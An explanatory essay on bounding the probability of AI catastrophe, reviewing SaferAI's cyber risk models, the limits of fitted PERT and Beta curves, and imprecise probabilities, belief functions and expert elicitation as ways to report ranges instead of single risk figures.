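# Bounding the Risk of AI Catastrophe with Few Assumptions about Probability Distributions

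## How AI risk models and safety cases produce a number

Quantitative risk assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) tries to estimate numerically how likely AI systems are to cause harm and how large that harm could be. Engineers developed the underlying methods for nuclear reactors and aircraft, whose ways of failing they could largely specify in advance. The methods fit AI systems badly because people use these systems for almost anything, and because the outcomes that worry researchers most, such as an engineered epidemic or a system beyond human control, have left no record from which to estimate their frequency.

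Analysts fill gaps in the evidence with expert judgement, which they turn into probability distributions without evidence for their exact form. Other methods let analysts claim only what the evidence supports and report a range instead of a single number. The benefit of a range depends on how analysts currently produce the single number.

Demand for these numbers is growing. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most AI-specific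 standards for risk management are little help because standards bodies wrote them for narrow systems, before general-purpose AI.

Informed people can differ widely in their forecasts of the worst case. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests), put it at 0.12 percent, lower by a factor of about 170. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed about the danger, so the gap overstates the spread of opinion at large. But an earlier tournament by the same institute also found a wide gap. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts gave human extinction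 from AI by 2100 a 3 percent chance and superforecasters 0.38 percent, and long debate hardly changed this. Both groups thought powerful AI about 90 percent likely by then, but they disagreed about what would follow from it.

### The vocabulary, and an invented attack

An example with invented numbers illustrates the terms. An attack has three steps, each with a success probability of 0.1. If the attack succeeds, the loss has a 5th percentile of $1 million, a median of $10 million and a 95th percentile of $100 million. How likely is one attempt to cause a loss above $1 billion?

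A *probability distribution* assigns probability to the possible values of a quantity. For a fair die, it assigns one sixth to each face. The *cumulative curve*, F(x), is the probability that the quantity is at most x, so for the die F(2) is one third. A *quantile*, or percentile, is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. In the illustrative attack, 95 percent of the probability lies below a loss of $100 million. The *tail* is the part of the distribution beyond its extreme quantiles, here the losses above $100 million. The *exceedance probability* of a size x is the probability that the harm is larger than x, which is 1 − F(x). If the illustrative attack succeeds, the exceedance probability of $100 million is 0.05.

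*Aleatory* uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether the next roll of a fair die will show a six. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as whether a stranger's die is loaded. Rolling the stranger's die a thousand times would show whether it is loaded, but the next roll would still be a matter of chance. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot inspect the models, and developers train these systems instead of assembling them from parts they understand.

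In these terms the illustrative question has two factors:

P(loss > $1 billion) = P(all three steps succeed) × P(loss > $1 billion, given success).

The six numbers do not determine either factor, because they do not specify whether the steps tend to succeed together or how the top 5 percent of losses is distributed above $100 million.

The question also concerns a single attempt, and the probability of harm can be much higher over many attempts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the event "this interaction causes harm" with the event "some interaction causes harm during the year". A harm with a one-in-a-million chance per conversation has about a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a million independent conversations. Two analysts who agree on every fact can therefore report very different risks if they choose different events.

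### SaferAI's six steps

A *risk model* is a chain of events from a hazard to a harm, with a probability or quantity attached to each link. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for building such models for AI. One is a Bayesian network for setting risk thresholds. The other, from the organisation SaferAI, goes all the way from a scenario to a sum in dollars, and Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set it out in six steps. They have tried it mainly on cyberattacks. The central equation is a product:

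expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attempt.

The team first lists every combination of attacker type, target type and attack type, which gives 560 scenarios for cyber alone, and keeps those that are plausible, historically common or likely to change with AI. It then breaks each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. For the probability of success, the parts come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines in a network. Each tactic in the model either works or fails, and the attack succeeds only if all of them work.

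In step three, the team uses incident reports and base rates to estimate every part for a world without AI, and a specialist reviews the values. To test the review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three, but only mildly to one. The team had raised its best guess for the step of gaining administrator rights from 70 to 90 percent, and he wrote only that the estimates "feel a little high". A reviewer who responds so mildly to a twenty-point shift will catch large errors but may well miss smaller ones.

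Step four picks an indicator of what AI can do, in practice a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Step five links the benchmark to the attack. Experts imagine a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but no harder ones, and estimate how often attackers with full access to it would succeed at a given step of the attack. Each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, between 50 and 100 percent, that the true value lies in that interval.

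Step six turns these answers into a distribution. The best guess serves as the mode, the most probable value, and the interval supplies quantiles. For a probability, the team fits a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a quantity such as dollars, it fits a PERT distribution, which is a Beta curve stretched between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, with the mean tied to the mode m:

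mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Logic gates then combine the parts. If the attacker needs every step, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities to give p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. If any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all, an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ). A CHOICE gate covers mutually exclusive routes.

The final calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, or repeated random sampling. Each pass picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's curves, and multiplies them. Many passes give a distribution of expected annual harm. Picking an expert at random is only one way to pool experts' estimates, and which way is best is a separate question.

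The spread of that distribution measures only how unsure the experts are about the *average* yearly damage, because the simulation has a single loop and all its randomness represents uncertainty about the parameters. It leaves out how much damage varies by chance from one attack or one year to the next. For example, a hundred attacks that cost $10 million each have the same average as a hundred of which ninety-nine cost nothing and one costs $1 billion. An expert who knew that average exactly would report an interval of zero width in both cases. Murray and colleagues hope to support claims of the form "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". Taken literally, such a claim must also account for chance variation, which would require a second loop inside the first. They list the two-loop version as a possible extension and omit it to keep the first attempt simple.

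### What the cyber models found

The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the six steps to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a top-tier state. In seven of them, expected annual damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical AI able to solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench (capture-the-flag puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws from bug-bounty programmes). The increase came mostly from additional attackers in some scenarios and mostly from a higher success rate or greater damage in others.

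Human experts supplied the estimates of AI's effect for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part, each asked for 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from an LLM prompted to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the shared scenario, the LLM's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 percent lower, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase calculated from the LLM's. Most of the study's figures may therefore be too low, as its authors acknowledge.

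AI appeared to reduce the risk in two of the cyber study's scenarios, partly because the simulated experts expected clumsy AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. The experts also often gave narrower and more symmetric intervals than the no-AI baseline had, which lowered the mean. Under the PERT formula, this can happen even when the best guess stays the same. For example, with a lower bound of zero and a best guess of $10 million, moving the upper bound from $100 million to $40 million cuts the mean from $23.3 million to $13.3 million.

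The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They offer the numbers for finding where experts disagree and for comparing risks.

### What enters without evidence

The result depends partly on evidence, or at least informed opinion, and partly on the modeling method. Murray and colleagues are open about nearly all of this, which makes their work a good example.

The shape of the curves is a choice of convenience. An expert gives only a low value, a high value and a best guess, and countless curves besides a Beta distribution fit those values. The methodology paper's reasons for using Beta curves are that they are flexible and mathematically convenient, and that their bounds rule out impossible values. The bounds are an advantage for probabilities, which can't exceed 1, but for dollar amounts the upper bound comes from fitting the curve.

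Among PERT curves that start at zero or above, the 95th percentile is largest relative to the median when the mode is zero. That curve's cumulative distribution is F(x) = 1 − (1 − x/b)⁵, where b is its maximum, so its median is 0.129b and its 95th percentile is 0.451b. The 95th percentile of a PERT curve is therefore at most about 3.5 times its median. In the illustrative attack it is 10 times the median, so no PERT curve fits. If an analyst used one anyway and matched it to the 95th percentile of $100 million, the curve would end at $222 million or lower. The simulation would then give a loss above $1 billion a probability of exactly zero, however long it ran. This does not refute SaferAI's figures, because SaferAI fits these curves to beliefs about averages, not to single losses. It does show that the choice of curve can determine a probability that the experts did not estimate.

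The OR formula for alternative routes also assumes independence, meaning that success on one route doesn't change the probability of success on the others. The models leave out any link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to draw more people. The models handle the steps of a single attack better, because they use the probability of each step given success at the one before. Jackson and colleagues observe that most models in the wider field assume independent parameters. They call this assumption "rarely justified", because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A model with ten parameters has forty-five pairwise correlations, and analysts rarely have data on any of them.

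Modellers usually allow for routes to harm that nobody thought of by adding a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm occurs by some path outside the model. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledges that its models do not include every path.

The methodology paper states that its estimates capture uncertainty about the mean, not the full range of outcomes. This leads to "a likely underestimation of the total risk" where distributions are fat-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total harm. The cyber study identifies damage per attack as likely to be fat-tailed. It also notes that decision-makers may prefer an exceedance probability, the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. Both papers recommend modeling the tail separately.

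Some simplifications raise the estimate. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as if safeguards did nothing, and that defences stay fixed while attackers improve. Nobody knows whether the errors make the estimate too high or too low overall. This is the main reason to doubt the methodology paper's claim that carrying confidence intervals through the simulation permits "top-level claims with high confidence". The intervals do not account for uncertainty about the curves, the independence assumption or the list of pathways, so the confidence is justified only if all three are right.

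Murray and colleagues considered imprecise probabilities, methods that work with intervals of probability from the start. They say these methods cleanly handle interval-valued beliefs and the difference between chance and ignorance. They chose a Bayesian network (a graph of linked conditional probabilities) instead because inference with imprecise probabilities "can be computationally demanding". This objection matters more for a large network than for a single chain. With four factors and at most fourteen steps, an analyst who has a range for each conditional probability and each quantity can multiply all the low ends and then all the high ends on paper.

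### Why a safety case needs a ceiling

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to build such arguments into their safety frameworks. A developer might argue, for example, that a model cannot help with a certain attack, or that its safeguards keep attackers out. Touzet and colleagues insist that a safety case does not replace a risk model, because it is not meant to map every path to harm or estimate how likely and how severe each would be. Jackson and colleagues describe using the two together, with probabilities from the risk model serving as evidence in the safety case's argument about deployment.

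Such an argument needs an upper bound on the risk, because "safe enough" means that the risk is below some limit. The methodology paper gives an example from civil aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Anyone who claims to meet such a limit has to show that the true rate does not exceed it, and even a careful estimate cannot show this if it may well be too low.

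Other uses tolerate more error. When a company is choosing which of three mitigations to fund, two models might disagree widely about annual damage but still rank the mitigations in the same order. Jackson and colleagues consider that agreement useful in itself. They conclude that lower-bound or directional estimates may be good enough for setting priorities, but that setting or enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds. If most of the pathways missing from a model are ones that a particular mitigation would block, however, the model will undervalue that mitigation and may rank it too low.

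Their paper, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, says that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because modellers can work through only a few scenarios in detail and the total leaves out the rest. This is a problem for safety cases. The claim is the workshop's judgement, not a measurement, and even "lower bound" may be too generous. A sum over some of the scenarios is sure to be a lower bound only if none of its terms is too high, and a model that ignores safeguards and new defences may overestimate some of them. A total that omits some scenarios and may overestimate others can't be relied on as either a lower or an upper bound.

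A developer who quotes a high quantile of the model's output instead of the mean still does not get a ceiling, because the quantile comes from the same fitted curves and omits the same pathways. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes a high quantile as the cautious choice and a low quantile, used to avoid needless regulation, as the lenient one. In the illustrative attack, an analyst using the PERT curve could quote the 99.99th percentile of the loss and still be below $222 million.

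## Imprecise probabilities and belief functions

In the illustrative attack, a PERT curve gives zero probability to a loss above $1 billion. Curves with longer tails give it a positive probability, and the three percentiles give no reason to prefer one long tail over another. An analyst can keep every distribution that fits the evidence and report the smallest and largest probabilities they give. The theory of imprecise probabilities explains how to do this consistently.

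A *credal set* is the set of all probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee in which each member holds one complete set of probabilities. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. One rule connects them:

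upper probability of A = 1 − lower probability of not-A.

The rule holds because each member's probabilities for A and not-A add up to one, so the member that assigns the highest probability to A assigns the lowest to not-A.

If the illustrative attack succeeds, the percentiles put 5 percent of the probability below $1 million, 45 percent between $1 million and $10 million, 45 percent between $10 million and $100 million, and 5 percent above that. They don't determine where the probability lies within each band. A loss above $50 million therefore has a lower probability of 0.05, if all the probability in the third band lies below $50 million, and an upper probability of 0.50, if it all lies above. A loss of at most $50 million has a lower probability of 0.50 and an upper probability of 0.95, as the rule requires. A loss above $1 billion, given success, has a lower probability of 0 and an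 upper probability of 0.05.

Many authors also require a credal set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change any lower or upper probability, because the probability of an event under a mixture always lies between its probabilities under the components. But convexity can matter for other purposes. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator who sees only the test results of AI providers. They prove that the regulator can design licences that attract every compliant provider and deter all others only if the non-compliant distributions of results form a closed, convex set. Otherwise a provider might appear compliant by switching at random between two models that each break the rule.

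### Prices, sure loss and coherence

Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed the theory most fully, interpreted lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. If a ticket pays $1 when an event happens, a person's lower probability is the highest price at which she would buy the ticket, and her upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell it. Someone with a precise probability of 0.3 would buy below 30 cents and sell above 30 cents. Someone whose range is 0.1 to 0.5 would do neither at 30 cents, because her evidence doesn't support either side of the bet. This interpretation also applies to bets with several payoffs, where the two prices bound an expected value.

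Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, explains Walley's rules through a game-show contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn without knowing its contents. Three prizes, in euros, depend on the colour:

| | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Second prize | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| Third prize | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

Suppose Jack would pay 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second. Buying both costs 10,500, but the two prizes together pay 10,000 on green or red and 9,000 on black, so he loses money whatever he draws. The first requirement on a person's prices is *avoiding sure loss*, which means that no combination of bets she accepts would leave her worse off in every case.

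*Coherence* is a stricter condition. Jack lowers his buying price for the second prize to 4,000 and sets his lowest selling price for it at 6,000. These prices don't expose him to a certain loss, but they are inconsistent with his price for the first prize. He is willing to buy the first prize for 5,000, which would leave him 5,000 ahead on green, level on red and 5,000 behind on black. Selling the second prize for 5,000 would leave him 5,000 ahead on green, level on red and only 4,000 behind on black. That is at least as good for every colour, so he should be willing to do it too, and 6,000 can't be his lowest selling price.

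*Natural extension* uses the prices a person would pay for some bets to work out what she should be willing to pay for another. Jack would pay 5,000 for the first prize and 4,000 for the second. At that rate, a one-fifth share of the second prize costs him 800 and pays 0, 1,000 or 1,800, depending on the colour, for a net result of −800, +200 or +1,000. Adding 2,800 to each gives 2,000, 3,000 and 3,800. The third prize pays at least that much for every colour, so Jack should be willing to pay up to 2,800 for it.

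Jack can be coherent without paying more than 2,800 for the third prize. His prices are consistent with an urn of two green balls and eight red ones, because the first two prizes are then worth 6,000 and 4,000 on average, and neither is below what he would pay. In that urn the third prize is worth 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.8 × 3,000 = 2,800. His lowest selling price is 3,000, because selling the third prize for that sum leaves him with +1,000, 0 or −1,000, exactly the result of buying a one-fifth share of the first prize. His stated prices therefore imply a range of 2,800 to 3,000. Natural extension is the least committal conclusion in the sense that any narrower range would require an opinion he has not expressed.

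The urn with two green balls belongs to a credal set, the set of all urn compositions that fit Jack's prices. Miranda explains that every coherent system of prices corresponds to one closed, convex credal set, and that the highest buying price for a bet is its lowest expected value in that set. A risk analyst can therefore leave the bets aside, write each piece of evidence as a constraint on the probability distribution, and look for the distributions that make the harm least and most likely. The probability range of 0 to 0.05 for the illustrative billion-dollar loss is the natural extension of the three percentiles.

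Coherence guarantees only that judgements are consistent with each other, so Jack's prices could be coherent but quite wrong about the urn. Miranda also warns that coherence may be too weak to produce informative conclusions. A range of 0 to 0.05 doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

### How a credal set differs from other statements of uncertainty

One coin is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses. Another has an unknown bias and has never been tossed. An analyst who must give a single probability of heads will probably say 0.5 for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the coins as alike in the *balance* of evidence but different in its *weight*. A credal set represents this difference by assigning exactly 0.5 to the fair coin and a range from 0 to 1 to the other. Philosophers dispute whether a rational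 person may hold a range as her opinion, but an analyst can report one either way.

A common alternative is to put a probability distribution on the unknown probability. For any single event, this averages back to one number. If every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss is

∫₀¹ q dq = 1/2.

The Beta curves in SaferAI's models are distributions of this kind, and their spread depends on the chosen shape.

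Even a flat probability distribution is a substantive assumption. Suppose an analyst knows only that some type of attack happens at a steady average rate between once a year and once in ten years. If the analyst assumes a flat distribution over the yearly rate, from 0.1 to 1, there is a 50 percent chance that the average gap between attacks is under 1.8 years. If the analyst assumes a flat distribution over the average gap, from 1 to 10 years, the chance is only 9 percent, even though the analyst's knowledge is the same. The set of all distributions over the permitted values avoids this problem because it is the same set whether the analyst works with rates or gaps.

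*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction into a simple learning program. The program takes a weighted average of hypotheses where there are grounds for the weights, and otherwise keeps the hypotheses as an unweighted set and evaluates each action by its worst case.

Averaging experts' probabilities can also create opinions that none of them holds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both consider the events independent. Their average probability that both events happen is (1/9 + 4/9) / 2 = 5/18. The average for each event alone is 1/2, so independence would require 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The averaged distribution therefore contains a dependence that both people reject. An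 analyst can avoid this by keeping the two opinions separate.

A *confidence interval* differs from lower and upper probabilities because it comes from repeated trials. If testers run one attack step 100 times and it succeeds 10 times, a standard 95 percent interval for the success rate runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. The 95 percent means that if testers repeated the experiment many times, at least about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. Lower and upper probabilities have no such percentage. They are the exact limits of what the constraints allow, so they can be wrong only if a constraint is wrong. An analyst who uses the ends of a confidence interval as constraints must account separately for the cases in which the interval does not contain the true rate.

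More trials narrow a confidence interval, but they don't narrow a range that comes from not knowing how two steps depend on each other if testers only run each step alone.

### Belief and plausibility

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a related theory in the 1960s and 1970s that counts the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. Lohn (2026) recommends the theory to policymakers in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. His first example is a six-sided die of which a person has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

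*Belief* is the weight of evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the weight of evidence against it. If a fair die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three hidden sides, the belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. Neither number depends on an assumption about the hidden sides. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides, by assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones.

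A *belief function* spreads a total weight of one over sets of possible answers. For the die, "star" gets 1/6, "blank" gets 2/6, and the undecided set "star or blank" gets 3/6. Belief in a claim is the total weight of the sets that guarantee it, and plausibility is the total weight of the sets compatible with it. "Star" therefore has belief 1/6 and plausibility 4/6, which are also its lower and upper probabilities, since the die could have anything from one star to four. The bands in the illustrative attack work the same way. Given that the attack succeeds, belief in a loss above $50 million is 0.05 and its plausibility is 0.50.

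Some credal sets have no matching belief function, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). One of his examples has two events, each with probability 1/2, whose dependence is unknown. Any of the four combinations (both events, only the first, only the second, neither) could have probability zero, so a belief function can't give any of them weight of its own. But "the first happens", "the first does not", "the second happens" and "the second does not" would each need a weight of 1/2. Those weights add up to 2, and a belief function's weights must add up to 1. Two steps of the illustrative attack, at 0.1 each, have the same problem, with weights that add up to at least 1.2. So when an analyst knows the probability of each step but not how the steps depend on each other, a belief function can't express that knowledge exactly.

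They are better suited to a single yes-or-no question. Lohn writes an expert's view of whether a catastrophe will occur as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that it will, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, adding up to one. Belief is C and plausibility is 1 − N. To connect the triplet with an ordinary probability he uses

p = C / (C + N).

The die's triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], gives 1/3.

Under this formula, a stated probability of 0.25 can come from very different states of evidence. An expert with no ignorance could have [0.25, 0.75, 0], which makes belief in catastrophe and its plausibility both 0.25. An expert with almost no evidence could have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which makes belief 0.001 and plausibility 0.997. Someone setting a ceiling on risk would treat these two experts very differently.

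Lohn applies the idea to the concerned and sceptical groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together, using probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001, which are slightly further apart than the groups' main results. The triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] reproduce those figures respectively. It is therefore mathematically possible that the groups had the same belief in catastrophe and disagreed only about the evidence against it, but Lohn infers from their arguments that their beliefs did differ.

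The conversion formula is questionable because it divides the ignorance in the same ratio as the evidence, even when there is hardly any evidence. Dividing the ignorance equally would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 0.499. A stated probability of 0.25 therefore fits that triplet only by convention, and nobody can recover a triplet from a probability without asking the expert for more information. Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

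### Combining two experts

Lohn next combines two invented experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident in a catastrophe. If neither has any ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The weight on which both support catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and the weight on which both oppose it is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The rest is conflict:

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Under *Yager's rule*, conflict counts as ignorance. The combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Under *Dempster's rule*, the analyst discards the conflict and divides the remaining weights by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The triplet becomes [0.042, 0.958, 0], so belief and plausibility are both 0.042.

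The results also depend on what the analyst makes of the experts' other 85 and 80 percent. These could be ignorance instead of evidence against catastrophe. Or the analyst might consider each expert only 30 percent reliable, which turns the triplets into [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Lohn works through all three cases:

| Assumption about the experts | Dempster's rule: belief, plausibility | Yager's rule: belief, plausibility |
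|---|---|---|
| No ignorance | 0.042, 0.042 | 0.03, 0.32 |
| 30 percent reliable | 0.078, 0.58 | 0.076, 0.59 |
| The remainder is all ignorance | 0.32, 1 | 0.32, 1 |

The same two statements can lead an analyst to a belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32 and a plausibility anywhere from 0.042 to 1. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming.

Dempster's rule gives 0.042, which is lower than either expert's own figure. When there is no ignorance, the rule multiplies the experts' odds, which is correct if they started from even odds and each has separate evidence. Ten experts who each said 15 percent would give a combined probability of about 3 in 100 million. That is reasonable if each has found a different reason why catastrophe will not happen, but badly wrong if all ten have read the same papers, and experts on AI risk do share much of their evidence. This error is dangerous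 in a safety case because it makes a low estimate of risk even lower.

Lohn says that both rules are meant for independent experts. For experts who judge the same evidence, he suggests *logarithmic pooling*, a kind of geometric average, which would give about 0.17 for the pair without ignorance. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, proposes another replacement for Dempster's rule when independence is doubtful. His rule takes the permitted combinations with the least conflict and selects the least specific of them.

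Yager's rule gives a wider range, but the width does not measure disagreement. If two experts both give catastrophe a probability of 0.5, with no weight on ignorance, they agree completely. The rule still finds a conflict of 0.5, because it multiplies each expert's weight for catastrophe by the other's weight against it and adds the two products. It then counts that conflict as ignorance, which turns their shared 0.5 into a range from 0.25 to 0.75.

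It is tempting to read a combined belief and plausibility as limits on the true probability. Lohn warns that this reading can fail when sources conflict, and Pearl finds a failure even without conflicting experts, in the puzzle of the three prisoners. Exactly one prisoner is guilty, and each has a probability of 1/3. The jailer names an innocent prisoner from among prisoners 2 and 3. If one of those two is guilty, he has to name the other. If prisoner 1 is guilty he can name either, and nobody knows how he would choose. Let q be the probability that he would then name prisoner 2. If he does name prisoner 2, Bayes's rule gives

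P(prisoner 1 is guilty) = q / (1 + q),

which lies anywhere between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both belief and plausibility, although nobody has learned anything about q.

The rule also gives 1/2 if the jailer names prisoner 3, so the belief that prisoner 1 is guilty rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever prisoner the jailer names. Someone who priced bets this way would sell a ticket paying $1 if prisoner 1 is guilty for about 33 cents before the jailer answers, buy it back for about 50 cents afterwards, and be certain to lose about 17 cents. Walley's main criticism of the theory concerned Dempster's rule, and Miranda notes that updating with the rule can produce probabilities that are incoherent with the original ones.

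In support, Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief functions "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In his next sentence, Pearl criticizes the available methods for turning that evidence into beliefs fit for decisions, because they cannot use the richness and simpler methods based on likelihoods compete with them. Pearl also concludes that the gap between plausibility and belief reflects neither the conflict in the evidence nor the degree of ignorance, whereas Lohn tells policymakers to attribute the gap to ignorance.

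Most of these objections are about combining evidence, so Lohn's two questions are still worth asking if an analyst reports each expert's answers separately. We don't know how accurate those answers would be. Lohn had not seen anyone apply belief and plausibility to AI risk, and he notes that analysts have had far more practice calibrating probabilities.

### When new information widens the range

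To update a credal set, the analyst usually applies Bayes's rule to every distribution in it and takes the range of the results. If the set allows every starting probability from 0 to 1 for a hypothesis, ordinary evidence never narrows the range, because starting probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change and the others still update to every value in between. Walley accepted this as a consequence of assuming nothing, and observed that only slightly stronger assumptions can lead to reasonable conclusions. An analyst who wants to learn from tests therefore needs some justified limits on the starting probability.

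An observation can even widen the range. This is called *dilation* when the new range is wider than the old one and contains it, whatever the observation turns out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Roger White, which involves a fair coin and a claim X about which a person knows nothing. Someone who knows whether X is true writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side, and the other on the tails side. Paint hides everything except the writing, so the person can't see which side is heads. Before the toss, the person gives heads a probability of 1/2. The coin then lands with X facing up.

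If X is true, the coin has landed heads, and if X is false, it has landed tails. With p as the probability of X,

P(heads, given X facing up) = ½p / (½p + ½(1 − p)) = p.

The person knows nothing about p, so her probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If not-X had landed up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − p, which has the same range. In the three prisoners problem, Bayes's rule likewise widens the probability that prisoner 1 is guilty from 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2, whichever name the jailer gives.

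White considers dilation a defect. He argues that if a person knows her range will be 0 to 1 however the coin lands, she should not start at 1/2. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) investigated the conditions under which dilation occurs in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) noted that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth acquiring before a decision.

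Updating on new information can lead to worse decisions when probabilities are imprecise. *When Ignorance is Bliss*, a 2014 paper, considers someone who knows the probability of an outcome and then sees a signal whose relation to that outcome is unknown. After she updates on the signal, her range for the probability becomes 0 to 1, and if she guards against the worst case, she chooses between the two possible predictions at random. If the original probability was close to 0 or 1, she would have done much better by ignoring the signal.

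On the opposing view, the wider range correctly reflects a dependence that was unknown all along. Someone confident of X should treat the X facing up as strong evidence of heads, and someone who doubts X should treat it as evidence of tails. The committee members all update sensibly, and their answers diverge because they disagreed about X from the start. Their disagreement was already visible before the toss, when the probability that the coin would land heads *and* show X ranged from 0 to 1/2. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) adds that the choice of updating rule always involves an assumption about how the missing information came to be missing, so the observation alone does not determine how the range changes.

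The illustrative attack supports the view that dilation correctly represents what is known. Each step succeeds with probability 0.1, and nobody knows whether the steps tend to succeed together. If a defender learns that the first step has succeeded, the probability that the second succeeds could be anywhere from 0, if the two never succeed together, to 1, if they always do. If the first step had failed, the range would be 0 to about 0.11. This is dilation, because either outcome widens the original value of 0.1 to a range that contains it. Keeping the estimate at 0.1 after the first step succeeds would mean assuming, without evidence, that the steps are independent.

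White's complaint still partly applies to anyone who treats a narrow range as a sign of ample evidence. The defender's 0.1 was exact even though she knew nothing about how the steps were connected. A developer who quotes such an exact figure in a safety case should say which observations would widen it into a range.

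## Asking experts for a few quantiles

In AI risk models, the constraints that define a credal set come mostly from experts. In *partial elicitation*, an expert states only a few features of her uncertainty, usually two to five quantiles or a single bound with a confidence level, such as "I am 90 percent sure that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds". The analyst turns each answer into a constraint and makes no assumption about how probability is spread between or beyond the stated values. The three loss percentiles in the illustrative attack are an example.

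The usual alternative is to fit a named distribution to the same answers, as SaferAI does. For example, a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) passes exactly through the three illustrative percentiles. Under that curve, the probability of a loss above $1 billion, given success, is about 0.0005. The percentiles alone allow any probability from 0 to 0.05, and the expert's answers give no reason to prefer 0.0005 to 0.01.

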